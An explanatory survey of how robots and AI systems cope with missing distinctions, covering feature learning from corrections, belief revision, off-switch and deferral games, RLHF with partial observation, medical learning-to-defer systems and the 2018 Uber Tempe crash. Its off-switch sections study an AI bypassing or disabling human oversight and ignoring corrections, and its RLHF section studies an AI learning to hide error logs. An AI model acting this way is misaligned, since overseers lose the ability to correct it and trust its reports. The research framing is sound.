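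The method failed when the participants themselves started from a different position, because some of the paths that kept the cup away from their bodies also kept it away from the laptop. The robot then became confident that these people cared about the laptop. A robot can therefore fail to detect a missing feature if that feature is correlated with a known one in the examples it has seen. The opposite error occurred when people were asked to keep the cup near the table. They lowered it gradually, while the mathematically best path drops immediately, so a single demonstration looked noisy even though the robot had the right feature.

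In a further study, 12 participants corrected the arm by pushing it. In half the tasks, the robot lacked the feature they were trying to correct, such as the tilt of the cup. An ordinary learning program then wrongly changed its weights for other features. The program that estimated its confidence made fewer of these mistakes and ended closer to the intended motion, and it did no worse when the robot had the right feature. But it didn't teach the robot to hold the cup upright.

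### From ten short movements to a new feature

Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2020), in *Feature Expansive Reward Learning*, use low confidence as the trigger for a lesson. Their method works as follows:

1. The person pushes the arm, and the robot estimates its confidence.
2. If confidence is high, the robot adjusts its existing weights. If it is low, the robot asks for several *feature traces*.
3. The person gives a trace by moving the arm from a place where the missing feature is strong to a place where it is weak. For the laptop, they start above the keyboard and move outward until they are comfortable with the distance.
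4. The robot trains a small neural network to give each position a number from 0 to 1 that falls along every trace.
5. It adds this number to its list of features, with a weight of zero.
6. It returns to the original push, uses it to set the new weight, and plans a new path.

The network φ learns from pairs of positions. It treats the person as slightly unreliable, so the probability that position s has more of the feature than position t is

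e^φ(s) / (e^φ(s) + e^φ(t)).

Each position in a trace should rank above every later one, so a trace of 39 positions, the average in the experiments, gives 741 comparisons. Ten such traces give 7,410. Another 90 comparisons train the network to treat all the starting points alike and all the end points alike, so ten short movements provide 7,500 training examples.

To set the weight, the robot compares the feature's total along the path it had planned with the total along the path the push implies:

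new weight = old weight − α × (total on the pushed path − total on the planned path),

where α controls how fast it learns. If the push cuts closeness to the laptop from 12 to 4 and α is 0.1, the weight rises from 0 to 0.8. Closeness to the laptop now adds to a path's cost, and the robot goes round.

This refines the robot's scoring, and it works only if the robot's data already contain the distinction. In the experiments, the arm received the positions of its joints and of the objects around it, including the laptop, but its features didn't use the laptop's position. Without that position, the network could at best have learned to avoid one spot in the room, which would stop helping once someone moved the laptop.

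Bobu and colleagues themselves first taught the real arm six features and tested each on 10,000 positions, many of them far from the traces. With ten traces, the network learned most features well, but it learned only the general shape of the most complicated one, which discouraged passing between two objects. When the researchers trained on positions and orientations together, the network picked up accidental correlations, so they used one or the other.

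They then compared the method with a program that learns the whole reward from demonstrations. In each of three tasks, the robot had two features and lacked a third. The demonstrations had more data points, an average of 61 positions each, but feature traces led to a more accurate reward at every amount of data tested. This is probably because a demonstration has to show both what matters and how much it matters relative to everything else, while a trace only has to show what matters. Traces also include bad positions, such as directly above the laptop, which a good demonstration avoids.

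The user study took place in a simulator because of the COVID-19 pandemic. Twelve people moved a virtual arm with a cursor, giving ten traces for a practice feature and ten for each of three test features. The features they taught were much closer to the experts' than to random ones. The difference from the experts was not statistically significant, but with 12 people that is weak evidence of no difference. Rewards built on these features were more accurate than those learned from expert demonstrations on the real arm, although an expert supplied the corrections that set the weights.

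These participants all had technical backgrounds, and the researchers told them which feature to teach. An owner who pushes the arm away has to work out what bothered them and how to demonstrate it. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that someone might not know how to teach an abstract feature such as comfort, and that strict limits would be awkward to teach with gradual movements. A follow-up, *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022), applies the method to robots that learn from demonstrations before they start work. In that setting, the person has to teach every feature separately before showing the robot how to combine them.

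### When the person lacks the distinction

An owner might push the arm away because they haven't noticed that the cup has a lid. A robot that assumes the owner can see the lid would learn to keep sealed cups away from laptops, which the owner doesn't want.

The maze experiments by Rane and colleagues, in which some simulated walkers ignored unlocked passages, suggest a remedy. Their program considers every combination of a reward R and a simplified picture of the world T, and updates both from the observed route:

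P(R, T | route) is proportional to P(route | R, T) × P(R, T).

A calculation with invented probabilities shows why this works. Suppose Alice picks the shop she prefers 95 percent of the time when she believes she can reach both, and otherwise goes to the only one she believes she can reach. The program starts by assigning a 50 percent chance that she prefers the bakery and a 50 percent chance that she knows about the unlocked buildings. In one district the bakery is on an open street, and she goes there. In two others it is behind an unlocked building, and she goes to the fast-food place.

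| Alice prefers | Alice knows about the buildings | Probability of these three choices |
|---|---|---|
| Bakery | Yes | 0.95 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.002 |
| Bakery | No | 0.95 × 1 × 1 = 0.95 |
| Fast food | Yes | 0.05 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.045 |
| Fast food | No | 0.05 × 1 × 1 = 0.05 |

Using all four rows, the program estimates a 91 percent chance that she prefers the bakery. A program that assumes she knows about the buildings can use only two of the rows and estimates the chance at 5 percent.

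Rane and colleagues also derive an upper limit on how much ignoring the person's picture of the world can reduce the total reward. The limit grows with the size of the rewards, the weight on future rewards, and the gap between the person's picture and the truth. The limit can be very loose. For example, if rewards lie between −1 and 1, the discount factor is 0.9, and the person wrongly believes that one door is locked, the limit is 180, but the total discounted rewards of any two plans can differ by at most 20. The mazes are therefore better evidence that the error matters. In *Concept Alignment* (2024), Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues argue more generally that people and AI systems need to align their concepts before they can align their values.

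A robot's low confidence therefore has at least two possible causes. The robot may lack a feature, or the owner may have missed a fact. If the owner has missed the lid, telling them about it would fix the problem, while ten feature traces would teach the robot a preference that the owner will drop once they see the lid.

### Letting a language model suggest the feature

Several recent methods use language to save the person some work, since an instruction like "Keep away from the laptop" takes only a few seconds to say. *Masked IRL* (2025) has a language model read the instruction, clarify it if it is ambiguous, and mark which parts of the robot's data are relevant. The robot then uses that guidance to learn from demonstrations. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) similarly uses spoken or written corrections to determine the features and demonstrations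 to determine their weights.

A robot can also look for gaps in what it has been taught before anyone objects. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) starts from the observation that people's demonstrations vary little in the features they are careful about. If every demonstration keeps the cup 30 centimetres from the laptop but the speed differs each time, the person has taught the robot about the laptop but perhaps not about speed. The robot describes the uncertain feature in words and asks for demonstrations that address it. In simulations and in a user study with a real arm, the robot recovered the intended reward better with these targeted requests than with random ones. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) uses the same kind of signal to choose pairs of motions for the person to compare.

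Variation alone can't show whether a person forgot about speed or doesn't care about it, so the robot has to ask. The robot can also measure variation only in features it can already calculate. *Asking Smarter Questions* assumes a list of candidate features, which might come from a designer or a language model. A language model would probably include distance from a laptop, because people often write about spilled coffee, but it is less likely to include something that only one household cares about. These methods make it much easier to select a feature from a long list, but if the list omits a feature the person cares about, the robot still lacks it.

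### What a new distinction does to old beliefs

Adding a feature changes what the robot can value. If its world model also gains cells, the robot needs probabilities for them. Suppose the robot expects to cross a desk on 60 percent of its trips and open floor on 40 percent. If it then learns to divide "desk" into "bare desk" and "desk with a laptop", it needs a probability for each.

The economists Karni and Vierø (2013), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, propose a rule for such cases. Ordinary Bayesian learning rules out possibilities and keeps the relative probabilities of those that remain. Their rule runs the other way. When new possibilities appear, the old ones keep their relative probabilities:

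P(A) / P(B) = P⁺(A) / P⁺(B),

where P is the probability before the discovery and P⁺ the probability after it. For the robot, "desk" and "floor" keep the ratio of 0.6 to 0.4. Since dividing the desk adds nothing outside the two old cells, the probabilities themselves also stay the same. If the robot discovered a third route and gave it a probability of 0.1, the other two would shrink to 0.54 and 0.36.

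Karni and Vierø derive the rule from assumptions about choice. One is that a person's ranking of bets on the old cells should not change because those cells have been divided. Suppose someone who values money in proportion to its amount is indifferent between receiving $10 if the robot crosses the desk and $15 if it crosses the floor. They must then consider crossing the desk one and a half times as likely as crossing the floor, a ratio of 0.6 to 0.4. If they are still indifferent after learning about the laptop, the ratio must be the same.

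The rule doesn't determine how the 0.6 divides, and the robot's choice may depend on this. Suppose crossing a bare desk is worth 1, crossing the floor 0.5, and crossing a laptop 0. If the desk's 0.6 divides into 0.5 for "bare" and 0.1 for "laptop", crossing the desk is worth 0.83 on average, which is better than crossing the floor. If it divides into 0.2 and 0.4, crossing the desk is worth 0.33 and the floor is better. Karni and Vierø admit that their theory doesn't predict the probabilities of new events, but argue that ordinary Bayesianism has the same gap, since it doesn't specify what initial probabilities should be. That is a fair defence of the theory, but a robot that has just learned a feature still needs a way to set these probabilities.

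Even the old ratio may have to change. Steele and Stefánsson, in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, imagine someone going to a cinema that might be showing a thriller or a comedy, in French or German. It then occurs to this person that the language might be easy or difficult. They think the owner is simple-minded and would choose an easy film, and they associate easy language with thrillers, so a thriller now seems more likely. To use invented figures, suppose they first gave a thriller a probability of 50 percent and now give easy language a probability of 80 percent. If they think thrillers make up 70 percent of easy films and 30 percent of difficult ones, the probability of a thriller rises to 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3, or 62 percent. The ratio of thrillers to comedies is no longer one to one, even though they only subdivided the old possibilities and added no others.

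A defender of the rule could say that this person should have expected a thriller all along, since they already knew about the owner. Steele and Stefánsson reply that the person couldn't have inferred this without the idea of language difficulty. Another defence splits the change into two steps, with the rule governing the first and ordinary learning the second. Steele and Stefánsson object that nothing prompts the second step, because the person receives no new evidence about the film.

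Mahtani (2020), in *Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes*, gives two examples that are harder to repair. In one, you are staying in a flat with Bob and his landlord, and you hear someone singing in the shower. You think the singer is equally likely to be either of them, until it occurs to you that there may be another tenant. In the other, someone is about to toss a fair coin. You assume that the tails side shows a lion, until you learn that on some coins it shows Stonehenge. The figures after each discovery are illustrative.

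| Example | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Singer | Landlord 0.5, Bob 0.5 | Landlord 0.4, Bob 0.4, another tenant 0.2 |
| Coin | Heads 0.5, lion 0.5 | Heads 0.5, lion 0.4, Stonehenge 0.1 |

Both examples start with two equally likely possibilities, then add another way for the second kind of outcome (a tenant singing, or tails) to happen. In the singing example, the landlord and Bob should stay equally likely, and the probability that the singer is a tenant should rise. In the coin example, the total probability of tails has to stay at 0.5, so heads and the lion should not stay equally likely. A rule that uses only the old probabilities and how the possibilities fit together has to treat both examples the same way, so it gets one of them wrong.

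Mahtani explains this by saying that people have attitudes towards possibilities they have never consciously considered. You would be astonished to find another tenant in a small flat you had visited for years, but only mildly surprised to find one in shared accommodation you had never seen. These dispositions help determine what you should believe once the possibility occurs to you.

Philosophers disagree about how much of the rule holds. Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, argues that Mahtani's cases show that we need a separate theory of how the set of possibilities changes before any rule for extending beliefs to the new set. De Canson, in *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, defends orthodox Bayesianism, treating every growth in awareness as a finer division of what the person could already represent. Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) loosened the original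 theory to let a discovery also rule out old possibilities. Pettigrew finds that the arguments that agree on how to respond to new evidence support several different rules for new possibilities.

A robot can at least count how often there is a laptop on the desk. As with the cheap insurance plans, though, the count may stop being accurate if the robot's own choices change the odds. Until the robot has a count, keeping the old ratio is a reasonable default, unless the new distinction is relevant to the old ones.

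Feature Expansive Reward Learning adds the new feature but leaves the robot's old weights unchanged, and some of them may be wrong because the feature was missing. Suppose people steered a robot away from their bodies, and it misread this as steering it away from a laptop. It would still avoid laptops too strongly even after someone taught it about bodies. Storing earlier corrections and refitting all the weights together could fix this, but would take more computation.

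### Time, silence and where to stop

At ten traces per feature, an owner with 30 concerns that the robot's features don't cover would have to guide the arm 300 times. Describing the concerns in words may cut this to 30 sentences, but the owner still has to notice each problem. Methods that repair an image encoder without a teacher avoid this work, but they don't target the distinctions that matter to a particular person.

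Learning from corrections also depends on somebody noticing the problem and being there to correct the robot. An owner won't push the arm if they have left the room, or if they can't see that it is slowly wearing through a cable behind the desk. A neighbour kept awake by the motor isn't close enough to push it. In all these cases the robot receives the same data as if it had done everything right. Even a push may not help. Bobu and colleagues suggest that in some settings a robot could ignore corrections it can't explain and carry on with its task.

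It is also unclear when to stop adding features. A robot that can recognize a laptop may still merge open laptops with closed ones and full cups with empty ones. Ten yes-or-no distinctions produce up to 1,024 cells, and twenty produce up to about a million, each of which needs a probability. In principle, the robot can stop once all the states in each cell have the same utility for the person. But to check this, it would need to know the person's utilities for states it doesn't yet tell apart.

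A robot can be highly confident and still lack a feature, because high confidence means only that its current features can explain the corrections so far. Confidence also becomes less informative as the robot learns more features, since a robot with many features can find some weighting that fits almost any single push. Bobu and colleagues expect that such a robot would need many varied corrections to reveal a missing feature. A designer has to weigh the burden of asking again against the harm that another distinction might prevent, and the robot's model can't estimate that harm until someone has taught it the distinction.

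## The off-switch game when the AI cannot tell good outcomes from bad

An AI that lacks a distinction can also defer to a human who has it. The standard model of deferral comes from *The Off-Switch Game* by Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016). In the game, an AI is considering an action that is worth U to a human. The AI's goal is to maximize value for the human, but it doesn't know U. It has three options:

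- It can act immediately and give the human no chance to intervene, which yields U.
- It can switch itself off, which yields 0.
- It can announce its plan and wait. The human then either allows the action, which yields U, or switches the AI off, which yields 0.

If the AI decides alone, the best it can do on average is the larger of E[U] and 0, where E stands for the expected value. If it waits, a rational human who knows U allows the action only when U is positive, so the result is U or 0, whichever is larger. That is never worse than acting and never worse than switching off. The gain from waiting is the smaller of these two quantities:

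P(U > 0) × (average U when it is positive) and P(U < 0) × (average loss when U is negative).

Asking lets the AI avoid the losses if it would otherwise have acted, and get the gains if it would otherwise have switched off. The AI therefore benefits from asking whenever U could be either positive or negative, even if it is almost sure that the action is good.

The result assumes that asking the human has no downside and that the human is the AI's only source of information about U. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that an AI with another source might disable its off switch, learn about U from that source and then decide. *The Veto Variable* (2026) concludes that deference depends on what the AI can learn from other sources as well as on how well calibrated it is.

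### Asking about a merged outcome

For example, a household AI in the off-switch game is tidying a desk, and its model has a single merged cell for "old papers". Nine times in ten the papers are rubbish, and throwing them away is worth 10 to the owner. One time in ten they include a document the owner needs, and throwing them away is worth −50.

| What the AI does | Rubbish (0.9) | Needed document (0.1) | Expected value |
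|---|---|---|---|
| Throws the papers away | 10 | −50 | 4 |
| Switches itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Asks an owner who looks at the papers | 10 | 0 | 9 |
| Asks an owner who sees only the words "old papers" | 10 | −50 | 4 |

When the owner looks, asking is worth 5 more than acting, so the AI should ask whenever the interruption reduces the payoff by less than 5. An AI that assumed the worst about every cell would switch itself off and get 0.

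The gain disappears if the owner sees only the AI's description. The message "Throw away old papers?" is the same in both cases, so the owner has to give the same answer. The best answer is yes, which is worth 4. An owner who approves every request without paying attention also gets 4.

Many people fall in between. Suppose the owner blocks a fraction d of the bad disposals and a fraction f of the good ones. Asking is worth 9(1 − f) − 5(1 − d), which is more than 4 only if 5d is greater than 9f. An owner who glances at the pile and blocks 60 percent of the bad disposals and 20 percent of the good ones gets 5.2. If the owner can't tell the two cases apart, d and f are equal, and blocking any disposals lowers the average below 4.

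The gain can also disappear because of how the AI represents the cell. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that if an agent plans in the usual way and can't learn more about a reward, replacing its uncertainty with the average reward won't change its behavior. An AI that stores only the number 4 for "old papers" therefore chooses correctly between throwing them away and switching off. But it calculates as if the owner always agrees, so it values asking at 4 too, and even a slight drawback to asking makes it act alone. An AI that keeps the 90:10 odds, and knows that the owner can tell the cases apart, correctly values asking at 9.

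The AI's error is worse if its model allows for human mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues represent a fallible human with this formula:

P(human allows the action) = 1 / (1 + exp(−U/β)),

where a larger β means more mistakes. At β = 10, the owner allows 73 percent of the good disposals and fewer than 1 percent of the bad ones, so asking is worth about 6.5. An AI that treats the cell as a single state worth 4 expects the owner to approve 60 percent of the time and values asking at 2.4. It calculates that asking would lose 1.6, when it would actually gain 2.5. In its model every refusal is a mistake, which gives it a reason to prevent the owner from refusing.

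Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove more generally that if an AI is certain of U, waiting is optimal only if the human is perfectly rational. They also observe that an AI that knew the human's utility function exactly could still cause a disaster if it lacked a key fact that the human had. A designer could try to avoid this by making the AI more uncertain, but the paper's simulations show that more uncertainty than the evidence supports makes the AI less useful, especially when it has many actions to choose from.

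*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that infers a person's preferences from their orders and then does what it estimates they would prefer. If the person sometimes makes mistakes and the robot's model is right, this robot does better than one that always obeys. But it will never follow an order that no weighting of its features can justify. In one of the paper's examples, three actions have the features (−1, −1), (0, 0) and (1, 1). No weights make the middle action the single best one, so the robot never takes it, however often the person orders it to. The detour around the laptop in the previous section is the same kind of case.

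Milli and colleagues found that a robot with missing features obeys less than it should, while irrelevant extra features make it obey more. A robot with missing features can even do worse than one that obeys blindly. They suggest using the person's first order to test for missing features. A robot that uses the weights under which the person's orders are most likely should nearly always obey that first order, so if it calculates that it should disobey, it is probably missing a feature.

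### When each side sees something different

In the original game, the human knows everything the AI knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption. In the paper's main example, an AI helps someone delete files by running a piece of code. Only the person knows which version of the operating system the computer has, and only the AI knows which version the code was written for. The four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

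| Operating system | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always asks, the person does best to refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0, which gives an average of 1. If the AI runs the older code without asking and asks only about the newer code, the average rises to 1.75, the highest possible. So even an AI that shares the person's goals can have a reason to bypass a perfectly rational person, because it has information the person lacks.

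Garber and colleagues prove that the AI can always defer without losing anything if its observations add nothing to what the human already sees. They also prove that the AI never needs to defer if the human's observations add nothing to its own. The second result covers an owner who sees only the words "old papers".

More communication sometimes solves the problem, since an AI that can send everything it observes can always defer without loss. An AI that asks for a decision should send its raw data where possible, as well as its own description, because the description cannot distinguish between states in a merged cell. A complete report of its model's state would still contain only "old papers", while a photograph of the desk might show the owner a signature that the AI's image encoder failed to register.

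Between these extremes, giving the human more information can make the AI ask less. In a variant of the file example, the person knows only whether the system is version 1 or version 2, and the AI always asks. When the person can also tell version 1.0 from 1.1, the best arrangement is for the AI to run one type of code without asking, and the average payoff rises from 1 to 1.33. More information never lowers the payoff if both sides play as well as possible, but it can if the person ignores the information that the AI's decision to ask provides.

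These results assume that the game has one round, that asking carries no penalty, that both sides have the same payoffs and know the rules, and that the human is rational. Garber and colleagues leave open how often situations like their counterexamples arise in practice. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) adapts the one-round game and adds utilities to the AI's goals that guarantee it accepts correction. According to *The Oversight Game* (2025), this approach doesn't require the AI to be uncertain about what people prefer. It could therefore help with an AI that sees no reason to ask, but the owner would still have to look at the papers.

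### Feedback from people who saw only part of what happened

People also guide AI systems by judging their work afterwards. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare examples of an AI's behavior, and a program uses their choices to infer a reward that the AI then learns to maximize. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies what happens if these people see only part of what the AI did.

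In one example, an AI installs software and the human evaluator reads a log. The AI can add an instruction that hides error messages. If a program doesn't appear in the log, the evaluator can't tell whether the AI never tried to install it or tried, failed and hid the error. An evaluator who thinks hidden errors are unlikely will prefer a log without error messages, so the AI learns to hide its errors.

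Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation, where the AI looks better by making people overestimate its results. They also define overjustification, where the AI gives up real value to stop people from underestimating its results, for example by producing a long log that nobody wants to read. They prove that if training favors a suboptimal policy over a truly optimal one, the suboptimal policy must show at least one of these faults. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons, evaluators who tend to choose whatever they believe has the higher expected value, and situations that look the same every time they occur.

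Training could instead take into account what the evaluators were able to see. Lang and colleagues show that this sometimes recovers the true values but sometimes leaves an ambiguity that no amount of feedback can remove. If two outcomes always look the same, feedback reveals only their average value, weighted by the evaluator's beliefs. The old papers show how serious this can be. With 90:10 odds, each of these pairs of values averages 4:

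| Value if the papers are rubbish | Value if they include a needed document | Average |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | −50 | 4 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 0 | 40 | 4 |

An owner who sees only "old papers" would give the same feedback in all three cases. Even an AI that could tell the papers apart would not learn from this feedback whether to protect the document or seek it out and destroy it.

In four small tests with a simulated evaluator, ordinary RLHF never found the best policy, while the version that modelled the evaluator's limited view found it in three. The feedback left the values ambiguous in the test where this version failed and in one where it succeeded. Lang and colleagues attribute that success to luck.

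### Systems that choose when to ask

Deferral already has practical uses, especially in medicine. In a field called *learning to defer*, researchers train systems to decide which cases to handle themselves and which to pass to an expert. *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (Doku, 2026) cites early work by Madras and colleagues (2018), who used deferral to make people and AI working together more accurate and fair, and by Mozannar and Sontag (2020), who treated the prediction and the choice to defer as a single problem.

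A well-known clinical example is CoDoC, which Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2022) describe in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis*. It works with an existing diagnostic AI that gives each scan a confidence score for disease. CoDoC uses past cases with a known diagnosis to estimate how often the AI and the clinicians are right at each score. It then uses the AI's answer at scores where the AI does better and passes the other scans to clinicians.

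The researchers tested CoDoC on past records from breast cancer screening in Britain and the United States and tuberculosis screening in Bangladesh. The table gives specificity, the percentage of healthy people the system correctly clears. In each row, CoDoC's detection of disease was at least statistically comparable.

| Screening | Compared with | Specificity before | Specificity with CoDoC | Human reads per case |
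|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast, UK | Two readers, with a third if needed | 96.1 | 96.9 | 2.1 before, 0.7 with CoDoC |
| Breast, US | One reader | 84.5 | 90.9 | 1 before, 0.47 with CoDoC |
| Tuberculosis, best result | AI alone | 62.7 | 67.7 | 0 before, 0.26 with CoDoC |

For the British programme, Dvijotham and colleagues report 25 percent fewer false positives and 66 percent less work for clinicians, though the specificities in the table imply that false positives fell by only about a fifth. For tuberculosis, CoDoC reduced false positives by 5 to 15 percent with three commercial AI systems but did not improve on the two strongest. All these results come from simulated workflows, and the researchers call for prospective studies to confirm the benefits.

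Later systems show similar reductions in human review. *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist* describes a system for grading liver scarring that reduced the need for a radiologist's assessment by 74 to 92 percent. The model was better than the radiologists at recognizing early scarring but worse at recognizing cirrhosis.

Deferring to an expert can help even when the expert is worse on average, provided it makes different mistakes. In *L2D-Clinical* (2026), a small language model classified medical texts and could defer to a larger one. On one dataset, deferring on selected texts helped even though the larger model was much worse, with an F1 score (a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1) of 0.765 against 0.911. On another, the two models scored 0.887 and 0.967 separately and 0.980 together, with the small model deferring on 16.8 percent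 of the texts.

The expert also needs useful information. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity in Matching Tasks* (2025), an algorithm passed some of its decisions about patients to human participants, who could see each patient's chances of success. The participants did so well that the best result came from letting them decide for all 20 patients.

### Whether low confidence reveals a merged case

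CoDoC decides whether to defer to a clinician using only the confidence score, so it treats any two scans with the same score alike. Suppose 1,000 scans score 0.02, and 20 of them contain a faint tumor that the AI's encoder merges with healthy tissue. The score is perfectly calibrated, since 2 percent of these people have cancer. But CoDoC can only defer on all 1,000 scans or none, so clinicians would have to read all 1,000 to find the 20 tumors.

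If half of the 1,000 scans contained a tumor, a calibrated score would be 0.5, and most deferral rules would refer them to a human. Confidence can therefore reveal a merge when the merged states are about equally common and the model has learned their frequencies. This works poorly when the bad state is rare, and not at all if the training data never included that state.

Confidence also doesn't measure how much a mistake would lose. The household AI can be 90 percent confident that the papers are rubbish. If asking reduces the payoff by 1, the AI should ask unless it is at least 98 percent confident, because a 2 percent chance of losing 50 is an expected loss of 1. An AI that asks only when its confidence is below 80 percent would throw the papers away. To set the threshold correctly, a designer has to know that the cell contains something worth −50.

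Dvijotham and colleagues tested how well any rule based on confidence could perform. They allowed CoDoC to defer in up to ten separate score ranges and trained it directly on the test cases, which gives an upper limit on its performance. For the two strongest tuberculosis systems, even this produced almost no improvement. The test can't show whether the radiologists had little to add or whether the cases where they could have helped had the same scores as cases where they couldn't. A rule that used the scans themselves might do better.

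Some evidence suggests that confidence scores can reflect distinctions indirectly. The breast cancer AI was less accurate than human readers at clearing healthy women over 70, and CoDoC deferred more often for this group even though age was not one of its inputs. These women's scores must have differed enough from younger women's to change how often the rule deferred. CoDoC recovered much of the lost accuracy but did not outperform the human reader for this group.

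Doku's results suggest when this will fail. Doku distinguishes uncertainty caused by too little data, such as a new customer with no history, from uncertainty caused by missing context, such as tastes that have changed. When data were scarce, accuracy rose almost steadily as the system restricted itself to its more confident predictions. On film ratings that changed over time, accuracy broke this pattern as often with a confidence measure based on the amount of data as with random abstention. Measures based on recency or disagreement between several models helped but didn't fully solve the problem. A merged cell is a case of missing context, so a model can have plenty of data about it and still be wrong.

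Even when the AI asks, its question may leave out a distinction that the AI itself has missed. *Neurosymbolic Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) describes a system in which a language model defers uncertain diagnoses to a clinician, with a written guide to the reasons for and against. This could save time, but a clinician who read only the guide would be like the owner who sees only the words "old papers".

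### Judging plans by the human's own model

A stronger proposal is for the AI to judge all its plans by the human's model of the world. Abram Demski suggested this in 2018 under the name "policy approval" and later renamed it *Policy Alignment*. The more common approach, value learning, combines the human's utilities with the AI's own probabilities. It chooses the action x with the highest value of

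the sum, over all states s, of P_AI(s | evidence, x) × U_human(s).

Policy approval uses the human's probabilities as well:

the sum, over all states s, of P_human(s | the AI does x when it has this evidence) × U_human(s).

One reason to do this is that a person's choices don't reveal their beliefs and values separately. Someone who ignores a possibility may think it very unlikely or may not care what happens if it is true. Policy approval needs only the combination of beliefs and values. It also avoids translating the human's utilities into the AI's cells, because the probabilities and utilities both refer to states in the human's model.

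In the old papers example, policy approval would give the AI a reason to ask. The owner's model separates rubbish from needed documents and includes the fact that looking at the papers would show which they are. By that model, "ask me when you find old papers" is worth 9, minus the burden of asking, while "throw them away" is worth 4. But the AI's evidence still doesn't show which papers are on the desk. If it can't ask, it gets only 4, and if it asks an owner who can't see the papers, the owner can't give a better-informed answer.

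The drawback of the proposal is that the AI may have to ignore its own predictions even when they are better than people's. Demski considers a plan that an AI expects to go well and humans expect to go badly, with no time to find out who is right. Suppose the AI thinks there is a 99 percent chance that the papers are rubbish, and the owner, who is away, would say 80 percent. The expected value of throwing them away is 9.4 by the AI's odds and −2 by the owner's. A value-learning AI would throw them away. An AI that follows policy approval would keep them, and if the AI's odds are right, the owner loses 9.4 on average as a result.

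A commenter on Demski's post objected that an AI that knows the winning lottery numbers should buy the ticket, even if its owner, who doesn't know them, would disapprove. Demski replied that the owner would approve of a policy of buying tickets if they considered the AI reliable about lotteries, and would otherwise have no reason to want the AI to buy them. By the same reasoning, the owner of the papers would approve of throwing them away if they thought there was more than about an 18 percent chance that the AI's odds were right, and used their own odds for the remaining probability. People therefore lose the benefit of the AI's better predictions mainly when they have no good grounds to trust them. That could be a large loss if the AI's abilities improve faster than people can check them.

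Policy approval also depends on the AI accurately modeling the human's beliefs and values, and human beliefs are often inconsistent. Demski acknowledges that some of the AI's evidence may also be incomprehensible to people. A person can't have a sensible opinion about how an AI should respond to a vast stream of data they don't understand. Demski suggests that the AI could evaluate a shorter, more abstract description of its policy, but admits that it's unclear what would make such a description correct. Such a description could easily merge two policies that the person would want to distinguish.

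## The 2018 Tempe crash: a missing category and a late handover

In the off-switch game, the AI waits for the human's answer before acting, but a car keeps moving while a person decides. Handing over control therefore helps only if the person has time to act.

On the evening of March 18, 2018, a test car running Uber's driving software struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An Uber employee sat in the driver's seat to supervise the software. In *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, used the car's records to reconstruct the seconds before the crash.

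### One person under three labels

The car scanned the road with radar, cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. Its software could label an object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other". It predicted the object's path from the object's earlier positions and a typical goal for that label, such as following the lane for a vehicle in a traffic lane. The software gave "other" objects no goal and predicted that they would stay where they were.

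| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stays still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stays still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Follows the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between staying still and following the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stays still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Follows the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stays still, partly in the car's lane |
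| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path |

The software never labeled Herzberg a pedestrian, and until 1.2 seconds before impact it did not predict that she would cross in front of the car.

IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude*, published before the final report, stated that the car could recognize pedestrians only near a crosswalk. The final report describes a narrower gap. The software had a "pedestrian" label, but it assigned no goal to a pedestrian away from a crosswalk, because Uber's design did not allow for people crossing there. The software therefore lacked a category for a person who intends to cross at such a place. If it had kept the right label on Herzberg for long enough, it might still have inferred from her speed that she was crossing.

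### Why each new label made the prediction worse

The software predicted an object's path from its label, its current position, and its earlier positions. Whenever the label changed, the software discarded the earlier positions and treated the object as new. It couldn't calculate a speed or direction from the single remaining position, so it had to rely on the goal associated with the label or assume that the object was still.

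At that moment, any two objects with the same label and position were in the same cell. As Herzberg walked across the left lane, she shared a cell with a car driving along it when labeled "vehicle", with a cyclist riding along it when labeled "bicycle", and with a box lying in the road when labeled "other". The difference between staying in the lane and crossing it was value-relevant, because an approaching car can safely pass a cyclist who stays in the next lane but has to slow down for someone about to enter its path.

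The sensors had recorded enough to separate these cases. Herzberg was about 10 feet from the median 5.6 seconds before impact, and 1.7 seconds later she had just entered the lane to the car's left. That lane began about 20 feet from the median, according to the NTSB's road measurements, so she was walking at roughly 6 feet per second. A straight line through those two positions, extended at the same speed, would have put her at the edge of the car's own lane about 1.6 seconds before impact, and the log first shows her partly in that lane at 1.5 seconds.

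It would also have left plenty of time to stop. At 3.9 seconds before the crash, the car was 243 feet from the point of impact and traveling at about 45 mph. Steady braking at 2.7 meters per second squared would have stopped it within that distance, and the software could brake at up to 7. By 1.2 seconds before impact, stopping in time required about 8.4, which was more than the software could apply.

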